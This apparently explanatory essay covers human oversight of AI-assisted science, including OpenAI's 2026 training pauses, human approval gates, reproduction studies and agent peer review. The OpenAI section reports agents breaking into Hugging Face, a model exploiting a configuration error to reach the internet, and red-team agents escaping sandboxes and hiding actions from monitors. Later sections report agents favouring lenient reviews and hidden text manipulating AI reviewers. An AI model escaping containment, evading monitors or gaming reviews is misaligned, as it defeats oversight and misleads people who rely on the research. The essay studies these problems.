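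The philosopher Paul Humphreys has a more radical worry, that machine learning could push people out of the centre of science. People design a neural network, but it builds its own internal representations during training. It spreads one feature over many nodes, and each node helps to represent many features, so its parts often don't correspond to any concept that scientists use. Scientists who can't translate what the network has learned into the terms of their field can't judge it by that field's standards.

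Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, restates this worry as a loss of epistemic control, which has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the method responds to standards that scientists in the field accept.
- *Tracing*: at least one scientist can explain, by those standards, how the method reached its result.

The polymerase chain reaction, a routine way of copying DNA, meets both conditions because biologists have standards for each step and can explain how the final product was made. A network that labels scans as cancerous because of non-medical information in the image fails the tracking condition, even if it scores highly.

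Ratti replies to Humphreys that opacity prevents control only for some goals. In cancer genomics, biologists can't turn a large machine-learning model into a mechanistic explanation of how the parts of a cell act on one another. But they can use the model to sort tumours into types, then compare these types with clinical and laboratory measurements. For that goal, they can still tell whether the model meets their standards.

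Ratti's other reply is that people make many of the choices that shape the system, including which data to use and how to measure success. One common measure is

*F*β = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*),

where precision, *P*, is the share of flagged tumours that are real, and recall, *R*, is the share of real tumours that the system flags. Suppose classifier A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and classifier B has the reverse. With β = 1, both score 0.72. With β = 2, which gives recall more weight, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.82. Which classifier is better therefore depends on how bad it is to miss a tumour, and people have to decide that.

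This is a good answer to the claim that people lose control entirely, but it is less useful to someone who has to intervene halfway through a project. Choosing β sensibly doesn't help her notice that the network relies on a hospital's label in the corner of each scan. Comparing the network's output with clinical data will reveal this shortcut only if the shortcut fails on those data.

Ratti also concedes that control runs in both directions. Because these models predict well but explain poorly, biologists who use them tend to put prediction ahead of explanation. The tool then partly determines the standards scientists use to judge it. This is one way the illusion of exploratory breadth could arise without anyone deciding that explanations no longer matter.

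### What scientists want to keep in their own hands

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by Ai2 in November 2026, describes researchers' views on where people should keep control. Ai2, a research institute that builds AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 US scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. They raised concerns about validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Many were glad to give AI time-consuming jobs such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. But several checked its answers against the original publications, because they feared that it would confidently make subtle mistakes or find only studies that supported a preferred hypothesis.

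Ai2 thinks checking an agent's answer is not enough. Scientists may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened. Most of this is epistemic access, but some of the scientists also wanted stronger limits on access to sensitive data about people, which would give them causal power.

The scientists disagreed about which tasks to keep for themselves. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about using AI to review other people's unpublished work. A political scientist worried that restrictions on what AI systems may discuss could obstruct research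 into political violence.

An early-career biologist limited their own AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach to students. This seems a sensible response to the danger for trainees. A task worth automating for an experienced scientist can still be worth doing by hand for a beginner, so a single list of permitted tasks for a whole laboratory would probably suit neither.

Ai2 calls the study exploratory and doesn't claim that it represents scientific opinion. The interviewees came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so the interviews are better evidence of what some scientists worry about than of how common those worries are. They also can't show whether scientists who want to check an agent's work do so when a deadline is close.

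### Stopping a system: OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The most drastic intervention is to stop the system. OpenAI did this several times in 2026 with systems it was using and training for its own research.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported one such pause. Some staff had been using a model trained to work on long tasks, and it failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

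A larger pause followed that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for it. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There was also preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it had resumed some smaller training runs, but its largest planned run was still on hold.

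OpenAI also changed who can stop a run and when. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, automated monitors check what the models do, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

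This rule makes stopping the default when people are unsure. An overseer can act on less knowledge, because she doesn't have to prove that something is wrong first. The rule also protects her from having to justify an unpopular decision. Its weakness is that an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble, even if everyone meets the targets.

Oversight on this scale is expensive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Experts told Fortune that computing alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

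Despite these measures, there was another incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

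The pauses show that OpenAI had the causal power to stop its own systems, but its epistemic access was less reliable. The tests had missed the failures that led to the pause reported in July, and the search in September began only because a model had reached the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, leaving overseers unable to see and stop them.

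OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume training. The company therefore has to judge the safety of models it wants to finish, a conflict of roles like that of the scientist who checks her own agent's result. Outside evaluators could reduce that conflict if they could confirm the repairs. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

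## How errors in joint research are found and corrected

Most errors in research are too small to call for pausing a training run, which stops everything a system is doing. For example, an analysis may use the wrong variable, or a compound reported as new may already be known. Nobody can fix such an error until a check exposes it. Research groups use several kinds of check that rely on different things. A researcher's approval relies on her knowledge of the field, rerunning an analysis relies on the original code and data, and a proof checker relies on the rules of logic. One check may therefore easily catch an error that another misses.

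### Human approval at fixed stages

A human gate is a point at which an AI system must wait for a person to approve its work so far. HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a multi-agent system that analyses social and health data, has three. A researcher chooses the question, approves the plan for separating cause from correlation, and decides whether to publish. She makes the first two decisions before the results exist, so she can't pick a question or a method because she likes the answer it gives. Language models propose questions, criticise plans and write the paper, while ordinary code builds the dataset and runs the statistics the same way every time.

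Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared HLER with a version that lacked both features. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same prompts for the reasoning agents they shared. In the ungated version, the model wrote its own code for the data and statistics, and the software moved to the next stage automatically. Each version ran 100 times, 25 on each of four datasets, and three experts rated the results.

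Critical failures occurred in 72% of the ungated runs and 16% of the HLER runs. The failures included questions that couldn't be answered with the data, faulty data handling, implausible assumptions about causes, invented references, and conclusions that didn't match the paper's own estimates.

| Dataset | Search results in PubMed | Failures without gates | Failures with HLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% |
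| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% |
| Qing-dynasty population registers | 2 | 88% | 16% |

Zhu and his colleagues expected HLER to help most with data that rarely appears in language models' training. They used the number of results in PubMed, a database of medical literature, as a rough measure of how familiar a dataset would be. Of the four datasets, only the Qing-dynasty registers fit the prediction. HLER helped least with the retirement study, even though it is less familiar than the UK Biobank.

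The 16% failure rate may also make HLER look better than it is. Even with HLER, the experts found the plan for establishing causes inadequate in 35% of runs, so fewer than half of those runs can have counted as critical failures. Without gates, 69% of runs had an inadequate plan and 72% failed. The difference may arise because an HLER run can end without a paper if a person refuses approval. The lower failure rate could therefore mean that people blocked bad papers, which protects readers, or that HLER produced better ones.

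Because the two versions differed in two ways, Zhu and colleagues did another 80 runs, 20 for each combination of features. These are the failure rates:

| | Model writes the statistical code | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| No human gates | 70% | 35% |
| Human gates | 45% | 20% |

Ordinary code alone halved the failure rate, while gates alone cut it by about a third, although the paper's title credits human attention. If the two features prevented failures independently, a system with both would fail in 0.70 × (0.35/0.70) × (0.45/0.70) ≈ 22% of runs, close to the 20% observed. A single run changes each rate by five points, so some overlap is possible, but the results suggest that people at the gates caught some failures that ordinary code would not have prevented.

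Gates also use up researchers' time, and Zhu and colleagues derive how much of it they deserve. Suppose a researcher spends a share λ of her oversight of one stage at the gate and the rest on watching the project in general, and an agent offers her *n* candidate outputs. In their model, the part of log quality that depends on λ is

*h*(1 − λ) − χ*n* e^(−*g*λ),

where *g* and *h* are the productivity of her time at the gate and in general oversight, and χ is larger when the candidates are more alike in quality. The second term is the burden of dealing with many candidates, which time at the gate reduces. Setting the derivative to zero gives

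λ* = ln(χ*ng*/*h*) / *g*.

With χ = 2, *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, she should spend 37% of her oversight at the gate when there is one candidate and 90% when there are five. If χ*ng* is no larger than *h*, she should drop the gate. It seems right that more candidates need more attention, but the experiment didn't measure how long anyone spent at a gate, so it doesn't test the formula.

A gate's main strength is that it operates even if nobody has noticed a problem. But the person at the gate may approve results without looking closely, especially if she has too many to read. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes a system for economic theory that makes careless approval a little harder. It has nine quality gates, none of which certifies that the work is correct. If the verdict at any gate is bad, the system pauses the run and reports what is wrong and how serious it is. The researcher can then go back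 to an earlier stage, edit the output, end the run or override the verdict. Only an override requires a written justification, which discourages her from ignoring the warning.

Gates don't prevent selective reporting either. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an earlier paper on the system, reports that a full run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs about a dollar in model use. In one case the system proposed eight questions about rural women in China. If a researcher tested eight independent questions and every true effect was zero, at least one result would still pass the usual 5% significance test with probability 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%. Zhu and Wang use the term "automated p-hacking" for running many such questions and reporting only the one that passes. HLER records every question it proposes, but this helps readers only if the researcher shares the record.

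### Running the work again

Anyone who has a paper's data and code can rerun the analysis without the authors' cooperation or a position in their laboratory. This is called *reproduction*. *Replication* means collecting new data to see whether the finding holds.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps researchers reproduce published social science papers. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a paper, its data and its code. Human-only teams worked without AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, and the organisers asked them not to read the paper, the code or the data themselves.

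The teams tried to reproduce selected results, looked for coding errors, and proposed two robustness checks, extra analyses that show whether a result depends on the authors' choices.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
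| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. A major error is one that could affect the estimates, such as a wrongly built variable. The differences in how many minor errors the teams found could be due to chance. The main problem for AI-led teams was overlooking errors, since they didn't raise significantly more false alarms than the others.

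It isn't clear why people found fewer major errors when they had ChatGPT. Among AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that teams relied on it too much. That evidence is weak because the difference wasn't statistically significant. Human-only teams that worked in the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than every other group, so the human-only advantage might not carry over to other software.

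The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound. AI systems now reproduce nearly all the papers in CORE-Bench, so the 37% figure is surely out of date. The figures for major errors may be less outdated, because getting code to run is a different skill from noticing that it does the wrong thing.

The experiment also shows the main weakness of reproduction, which is that it can miss errors in the code. Every event included two papers that the organisers already knew had coding errors, yet they had reproduced the selected results of all the papers with only small adjustments. If the code drops the wrong people from the sample, running it again drops the same people and gives the same wrong number. Reproduction catches results that don't follow from the authors' code and data. To find an error in the code, somebody has to read it and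 compare it with the method described in the paper, and finding an error in the data may require new data.

A study can't be reproduced if its authors don't share their materials. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study of 204 papers in *Science*, in which researchers requested the materials behind each paper but could reproduce only 26% of the papers. Joint research could do much better, because an agent's software can save every command the agent runs. Reproducing a study is also expensive, at about $365 on average for ten leading economics journals. If an AI system could reliably reproduce even 37% of papers, people would only have to reproduce the rest, which would save about $135 per paper before the cost of the AI. People would still have to look for errors in the papers that the AI reproduced.

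### Agents that correct one another

AI agents can also check each other's work before it reaches a gate or publication. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, 35 laboratories let agents do research on a shared platform run by alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints. Times Higher Education reports that 936 agents published 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. People chose broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, experiments and analyses. All the research was computational, on topics such as how to train language models.

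Agents routinely withdrew preliminary claims in public and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. One agent posted a correction to its headline result before finishing the work, because it thought the correction "should not sit unshared". An agent that leads a single study has no career to protect, so it may find it easier to withdraw a claim than a scientist applying for jobs would.

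But discussion among agents wasn't enough to make the research rigorous. When evaluation relied on the manuscript alone, agents often overlooked errors in the code and overstated null findings, for example by treating a failure to detect an effect as proof that there was none. In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers also ran the code on the original data, which exposed flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

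Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that when reviewers' important objections were tested by running the code, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. Running the code therefore settled questions that reading had not. The article doesn't make clear whether the conclusions that changed were the papers' or the reviewers', so the figure could mean either that many published findings were wrong or that many objections that looked convincing on paper were wrong.

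Two AI judges also compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports the average scores out of ten:

| | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
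| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The rigour scores are somewhat suspect because the judges rated the text, which didn't reveal errors found through the agents' journal. Careful wording could also raise the score for matching claims to evidence without improving the experiment.

The novelty scores seem to understate the gap between human and agent papers. Human papers scored only 0.4 points higher, but 89% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, agents tended to study small open-weight models and make slight variations on existing benchmarks. Mutual correction would not fix this, because an error-free study may still not be worth doing.

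Errors also have to be fixed once they are found, but the agents in the NeurIPS test by Kirgis and colleagues mostly answered valid criticism by adding caveats. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that when several review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs to work out what had gone wrong.

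Another experiment found the same weakness in individual steps of reasoning. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that researchers annotated 619 scientific reasoning tasks carried out by AI agents. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks, and used contradictory evidence to change their output in only 26%. The public retractions on alphaXiv show that agents can do better, but they don't show how many claims the agents should have withdrawn and didn't.

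### Machine-checked proof

Lean, a widely used proof checker, has a small core program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. The result is the same whether a mathematician or an AI agent wrote the proof, and it doesn't depend on anyone finding the argument plausible or being willing to change their mind. If the proof passes, the core program has no bugs, and the axioms are sound, then the statement in the file is true.

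A proof checker's guarantee covers only the exact formal statement it checked, which may differ from the theorem someone meant to prove. For example, someone trying to prove that all groups of a certain kind have a useful property might accidentally require the groups to have both exactly five members and an even number of members. No such group exists, so the statement is trivially true and the checker will correctly accept a proof of it. Definitions can also cause a mismatch. Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. It will therefore accept a proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

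A Lean file can also include an extra axiom that amounts to assuming the conclusion. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so anyone who checks that list can easily detect this.

A person who understands the subject has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This usually takes much less time than checking the proof, because a proof of 200,000 lines may establish a statement of ten lines. But she also has to read the definitions that the statement uses, and the definitions behind those. She can test the definitions by trying to prove some simple facts that ought to follow from them. If those facts don't follow, or if something absurd does, the definitions are wrong.

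In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. One manuscript is about the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for a special class of shapes called CM abelian varieties. Even a correct proof for this class would leave the general conjecture open, so the exact statement of the result matters.

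Even if Lean had accepted proofs for all 722 manuscripts, and a mathematician needed only an hour to compare each formal statement with the intended theorem, the comparisons would take her about 18 working weeks. Results without a formal proof could take days each. People would still have to decide which theorems are new and which are interesting, and software gives limited help with this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a 2026 benchmark in which ten systems for scoring novelty recognised copied or paraphrased claims more reliably than claims whose parts were scattered over several earlier papers.

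Most of science can't use this kind of check. A checker can confirm that a conclusion about a drug follows from certain assumptions, but not that the cells in the dish behaved as recorded.

### Criticism after publication

Other scientists who read the paper can still find errors that survive all of this. The best-known case in joint research is A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) recount that the A-Lab team claimed in 2023 to have made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, with a success rate of 71%, which implies about 58 attempts.

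Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the A-Lab paper's claims in a series of posts on X that spread widely. He and Leslie Schoop then reanalysed the results and found that none of the compounds was new, and that many of the "discoveries" came from reinterpretations or errors of analysis. The A-Lab team eventually responded with a formal correction in *Nature*, revising the original paper's status and acknowledging its limitations.

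Chemists usually identify a powder by how it scatters X-rays. A new compound in which two metals alternate in a regular pattern can scatter X-rays almost like a known compound in which the same metals occupy random positions. Software that tests only for the new compound may report a match even when the powder is the known one. A chemist who knows the older compound would think of testing for it too.

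The claim that the compounds were new was also hard for a machine to check, because checking it meant comparing each compound with everything chemists had already made, including compounds that a database may list under a slightly different structure. Da Silva and colleagues contrast A-Lab with a mobile robot that ran experiments to improve a light-driven catalyst. That robot's goal was a quantity that instruments can measure, and people set the limits of the search and interpreted the trends.

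Outside critics need no permission, so they can catch errors that the authors and the journal have both missed. Such errors are common enough. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* concludes from earlier research that human peer review detects fewer errors than people commonly assume, and that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. But critics choose what to criticise. A-Lab's claims were famous, and a mistake in a routine paper about one compound might have attracted no critics. Their corrections also come after other researchers have had time to rely on the claim. Critics need the underlying measurements too, since Palgrave and Schoop could hardly have done their reanalysis from a success rate alone.

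### Checks that miss the same errors

Adding more checks can compensate for the weaknesses of each one, but it helps less if the checks miss the same errors.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In general, if each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

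With ρ = 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of errors, three times as many as if their misses were independent. When one reviewer misses an error, the other also misses it 60% of the time instead of 20%. To bring the joint miss rate down to 4% with the same correlation, each reviewer would have to miss only about 7% of errors.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated because some errors are invisible to every reviewer of a certain kind. Suppose 10% of errors are in the code and all the reviewers read only the text. If each reviewer misses 20% of all errors, she misses every error in the code and one in nine of the rest. Two such reviewers together miss 11.1% of errors, even if they are otherwise independent, and a hundred still miss 10%. Adding one reviewer who runs the code to the first two would therefore catch more errors than adding ninety-eight who read only the text, even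 if she read the text badly.

AI reviewers may be especially prone to this, because a laboratory can easily use copies of one model for every task. In the earlier HLER experiments, the average draft score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of ten over several rounds of revision, but the same model wrote the papers and scored them. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that this may be circular. An agent could raise its score by removing what the reviewing model marks down, while errors that neither agent can detect remain. Models in studies covered by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also favoured their own outputs, which is another reason not to have a model grade its own work.

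A check on AI-written research is more independent when the reviewer uses a different model and examines the study's records as well as the paper. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes a system that does both. Its reviewer runs on a different family of models and repeats the study from the saved records before the agent that wrote the paper revises it. Repeating the study is probably more dependable than changing the model, since models from different companies may have learned the same mistaken assumption from similar training data. Fujimura reports that all five runs produced a revised paper that others can recompute, and that external AI reviewers judged the papers at or near workshop level. Those reviewers read only the papers, so they could not check them against the records as the system's own reviewer did.

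A laboratory could measure the correlation between reviewers' misses by planting errors. If it plants 100 errors and two reviewers each miss 20, about four of those misses should overlap by chance. An overlap of twelve would indicate a correlation of 0.5. The result holds only for the kind of error planted, but the laboratory most needs to know about errors nobody thought of.

The chance of catching an error also depends on how a group combines the verdicts. The 4% figure applies only if one objection is enough to hold up a paper. If an agent instead shows a flawed paper to three independent reviewers and relies on the most lenient, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. Extra reviewers then make it easier for errors to get through. The agents in the NeurIPS test came close to doing this when they relied on their most generous review tool.

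People can lose their independence as well. Two people who trust the same AI summary are closer to one reviewer than to two.

### AI tools as judges of research

AI tools that evaluate research would be useful because the number of papers is growing faster than journals can find reviewers, and software can apply the same criteria to thousands of papers. But a tool that scores consistently also repeats its mistakes across papers, while human reviewers who disagree at random may catch different errors.

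Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, argues against treating such tools as neutral arbiters. Her main concern is "inference by false ascent", which happens when people describe a measure designed for one concrete purpose in more abstract terms, and the abstract description then seems to justify uses the measure doesn't suit. The journal impact factor, for example, began as a way to help librarians choose which journals to buy. People came to see it as a measure of "scientific impact", and then used it to judge individual articles and authors.

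Lee's main example is a set of machine-learning models by Yang, Youyou and Uzzi that predict whether a study will replicate. They trained the models on 96 psychology studies that other researchers had tried to replicate. On 317 further studies, the models were right 65% to 78% of the time, compared with about 52% for prediction markets and 48% for surveys in a separate pool of projects. But success depends on what counts as a replication. The project that supplied the training data reported several measures:

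| What counts as success | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| The new result is statistically significant in the same direction | 36% |
| The replication team judges that the study replicated | 39% |
| The original effect lies within the new study's margin of error (its 95% confidence interval) | 47% |
| The old and new data together show a significant effect in the original direction | 68% |

The models learned to predict the replication team's judgment. Lee says that Yang and colleagues described this as predicting "replicability" and recommended the models for improving confidence in findings, and that combining all the data would suit that purpose better.

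These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same replication. Suppose the original study estimates an effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15, and a smaller replication estimates 0.35 with a standard error of 0.25. The replication fails by the test of statistical significance, since 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 is below the usual threshold of 1.96. But weighting each estimate by its precision gives a combined effect of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.13. The ratio of effect to standard error rises from 2.7 in the original study to 3.0, so the replication has strengthened the evidence for the effect.

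The combined measure has its own bias. Journals prefer positive results, so published effects tend to be too large, and combining an inflated estimate with a new one keeps some of the inflation. This supports Lee's wider point that no measure of replication is best for every purpose. It also means that retraining the models on the 68% measure would not by itself solve the problem.

The accuracy figures should also be compared with a baseline. If 39% of studies replicate, a program that always predicts failure is right 61% of the time. If the 317 test studies had a similar mix, an accuracy of 65% would be only about 4 percentage points better than that, while 78% would be about 17 points better.

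Lee wants scientific communities to keep questioning what each tool is for and how reliable it is for that purpose. This is reasonable, and it doesn't rule out using the tools. A laboratory that can rerun only ten of its forty analyses needs software that chooses which ones better than chance, and an AI judge with many faults could do that. Using the same judge to decide which of the forty are correct would require far better evidence, including evidence about errors that both people and the judge tend to miss.

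A judge that works well in tests may also stop working once authors know about it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites research in which text hidden in a submission manipulated AI reviewers' verdicts. Rerunning the code avoids this problem because hidden praise for a paper doesn't affect the code's results.

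## Whether competition would weaken human correction

A check catches errors only in laboratories that keep using it. If competition favours laboratories that skip it, the check could become rare even if everyone agrees that it works.

### The argument in four premises

The worry rests on four premises:

1. *Reward*: funders, employers and customers reward joint systems for their output, and other groups copy the most productive ones.
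2. *Cost*: human checks reduce output.
3. *Delay*: much of the benefit of a check arrives after the rewards have gone out, or goes to other people.
4. *Inheritance*: copies of a joint system check about as much as the original did.

If all four are true, checking declines unless the conditions of reward change.

This argument is reconstructed from the work of several authors. Smaldino and McElreath's model of laboratories contains the premises about reward, cost and inheritance, but it doesn't include AI systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the cost premise to companies, and expect those that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against those that hand substantial control to AI. Rainey's example in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, a firm that stores its routines in portable AI, suggests how copies could inherit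 their level of checking.

The delay premise needs the most reconstruction. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) come closest to it in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. They note that language models can make fluent, confident text very easy to produce, with little connection to verification or anyone's reputation. Selection may then favour persuasive output over laborious verification.

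A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. Suppose checking costs a laboratory *k* units of output and saves science as a whole *b* units, and a share *s* of the saving returns to the laboratory before anyone decides whom to fund or copy. Checking helps the laboratory compete only if

*sb* > *k*.

If a laboratory spends 20 units on checks that save science 50 units, and 30% of that saving returns to the laboratory, it gets back only 15. The laboratory is then 5 units worse off, even though science as a whole is 30 units better off.

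### How well the premises hold

The evidence for the reward premise is indirect. Hao and colleagues found that researchers who used AI published more and led projects sooner, but they didn't measure how carefully anyone checked the results. The premise also depends on how results are judged. A hiring committee that counts papers rewards a wrong result as much as a right one, while a proof checker or a clinical trial doesn't.

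The laboratory model assumes that researchers are honest, which may not hold once they delegate work. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when a machine acted for them, and preferred machines that would cheat without being explicitly told to.

Kulveit and colleagues' claim about cost is a forecast, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a person needs two days to check an analysis. If a postdoc takes 20 days to produce it, the check takes up 2/22 of the total time, or about 9%. If an agent produces it in one day, the same check takes up 2/3, or about 67%. An unchanged human check therefore reduces output by a much larger share when agents work faster.

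Some checks save work, as when Semon Rezchikov learned quickly that an idea was a dead end. Others take little effort because software does them. But in the HLER experiments, ordinary code prevented more failures than human gates did, so a laboratory that competed on reliability might sensibly keep the code and drop the gates. Competition would then preserve checking but weaken human correction, and errors that only a person would notice would get through.

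In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks introduces his argument with a story of how a company might drop its checks on AI without ever deciding that they don't matter. People first check the AI's outputs carefully, then remove oversight for efficiency after months or years without needing to correct anything. But a hundred analyses in a row without a mistake are still compatible with an error rate of 3%, which would produce such a run about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). If the reviewer misses 80% of errors, a hundred approvals in a row are compatible with an error rate of 15%, because the reviewer would catch errors in only 3% of the analyses.

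The delay premise fits some cases better than others. Outside chemists, for example, showed what was wrong with A-Lab's claims. But a laboratory that builds on its own results for ten years will run into many of its own errors, so it gets more of the benefit of checking than one that relies on two-year contracts. Han and colleagues also argue that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. If so, AI companies have more reason to check than the premise implies.

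The inheritance premise has the least evidence, because nobody seems to have measured whether new laboratories keep the checking steps in the AI workflows they copy. But the argument may not need this premise. Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of retention, so careless methods could spread among existing laboratories. A laboratory head who sees rivals gain by skipping checks can also skip them without inheriting anything. That would be a response to incentives rather than selection, but it would lead to the same published errors.

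### A model of two ways to use AI

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models a similar conflict between what helps individuals and what helps groups, though it is about skill rather than checking. It distinguishes people who use AI as a *complement*, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, from people who use it as a *substitute*, letting it produce most of the output.

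In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find, whose skill is *z*. A learner's new skill is drawn at random from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve suited to modeling the best of several attempts. The curve peaks at *z* − *α*, where *α* is the typical learning error, and *β* sets how widely the results spread. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both *α* and *β*, and that using it as a substitute reduces them more. People also copy one another's way of using AI, and are more likely to copy someone more skilled than they are.

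The average learner ends up at *z* − *α* + 0.58*β*, while the best of *n* learners ends up, on average, at

*z* − *α* + *β*(ln *n* + 0.58).

The spread therefore matters far more for the best learner than for the average one. In one comparison, Zhong and colleagues let the complement cut *α* by 20% and *β* by 5%, and let the substitute halve both. With 1,000 people and, for illustration, *α* = 10 and *β* = 2 without AI, the change from the previous generation's best skill is:

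| Everyone uses | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −8.8 | +5.0 |
| AI as a complement | −6.9 | +6.2 |
| AI as a substitute | −4.4 | +2.5 |

Substitute users have the highest average skill, so others copy them. But a population of substitute users produces fewer outstanding people to learn from, and its highest skill level grows more slowly. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, the population that adopted the substitute did better at first, but the one that adopted the complement overtook it after 18 generations.

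Zhong and colleagues found that the substitute was still the only strategy to survive when everyone mixed. All learners have access to the same best person, so substitute users benefit from complement users' discoveries, but only complement users have the lower average skill. This is another form of the delay premise.

Group structure can change the outcome. They divided 1,000 people into three groups: one without AI, one in which 10% began as complement users, and one in which 10% began as substitute users. When they reserved 85% of encounters for members of the same group, the complement spread through all three groups, but without this boundary the substitute took over. With other parameters, the complement spread reliably only when more than about 90% of encounters were within the same group. The boundary keeps substitute users out long enough for the complement group's discoveries to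 accumulate.

The paper lists the same accuracy gain for both uses of AI in the 85% simulation. This is probably a misprint, because it contradicts the model's assumption and would remove the substitute's individual advantage. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support, and that AI might let people learn so quickly that they reach a very high level before progress slows.

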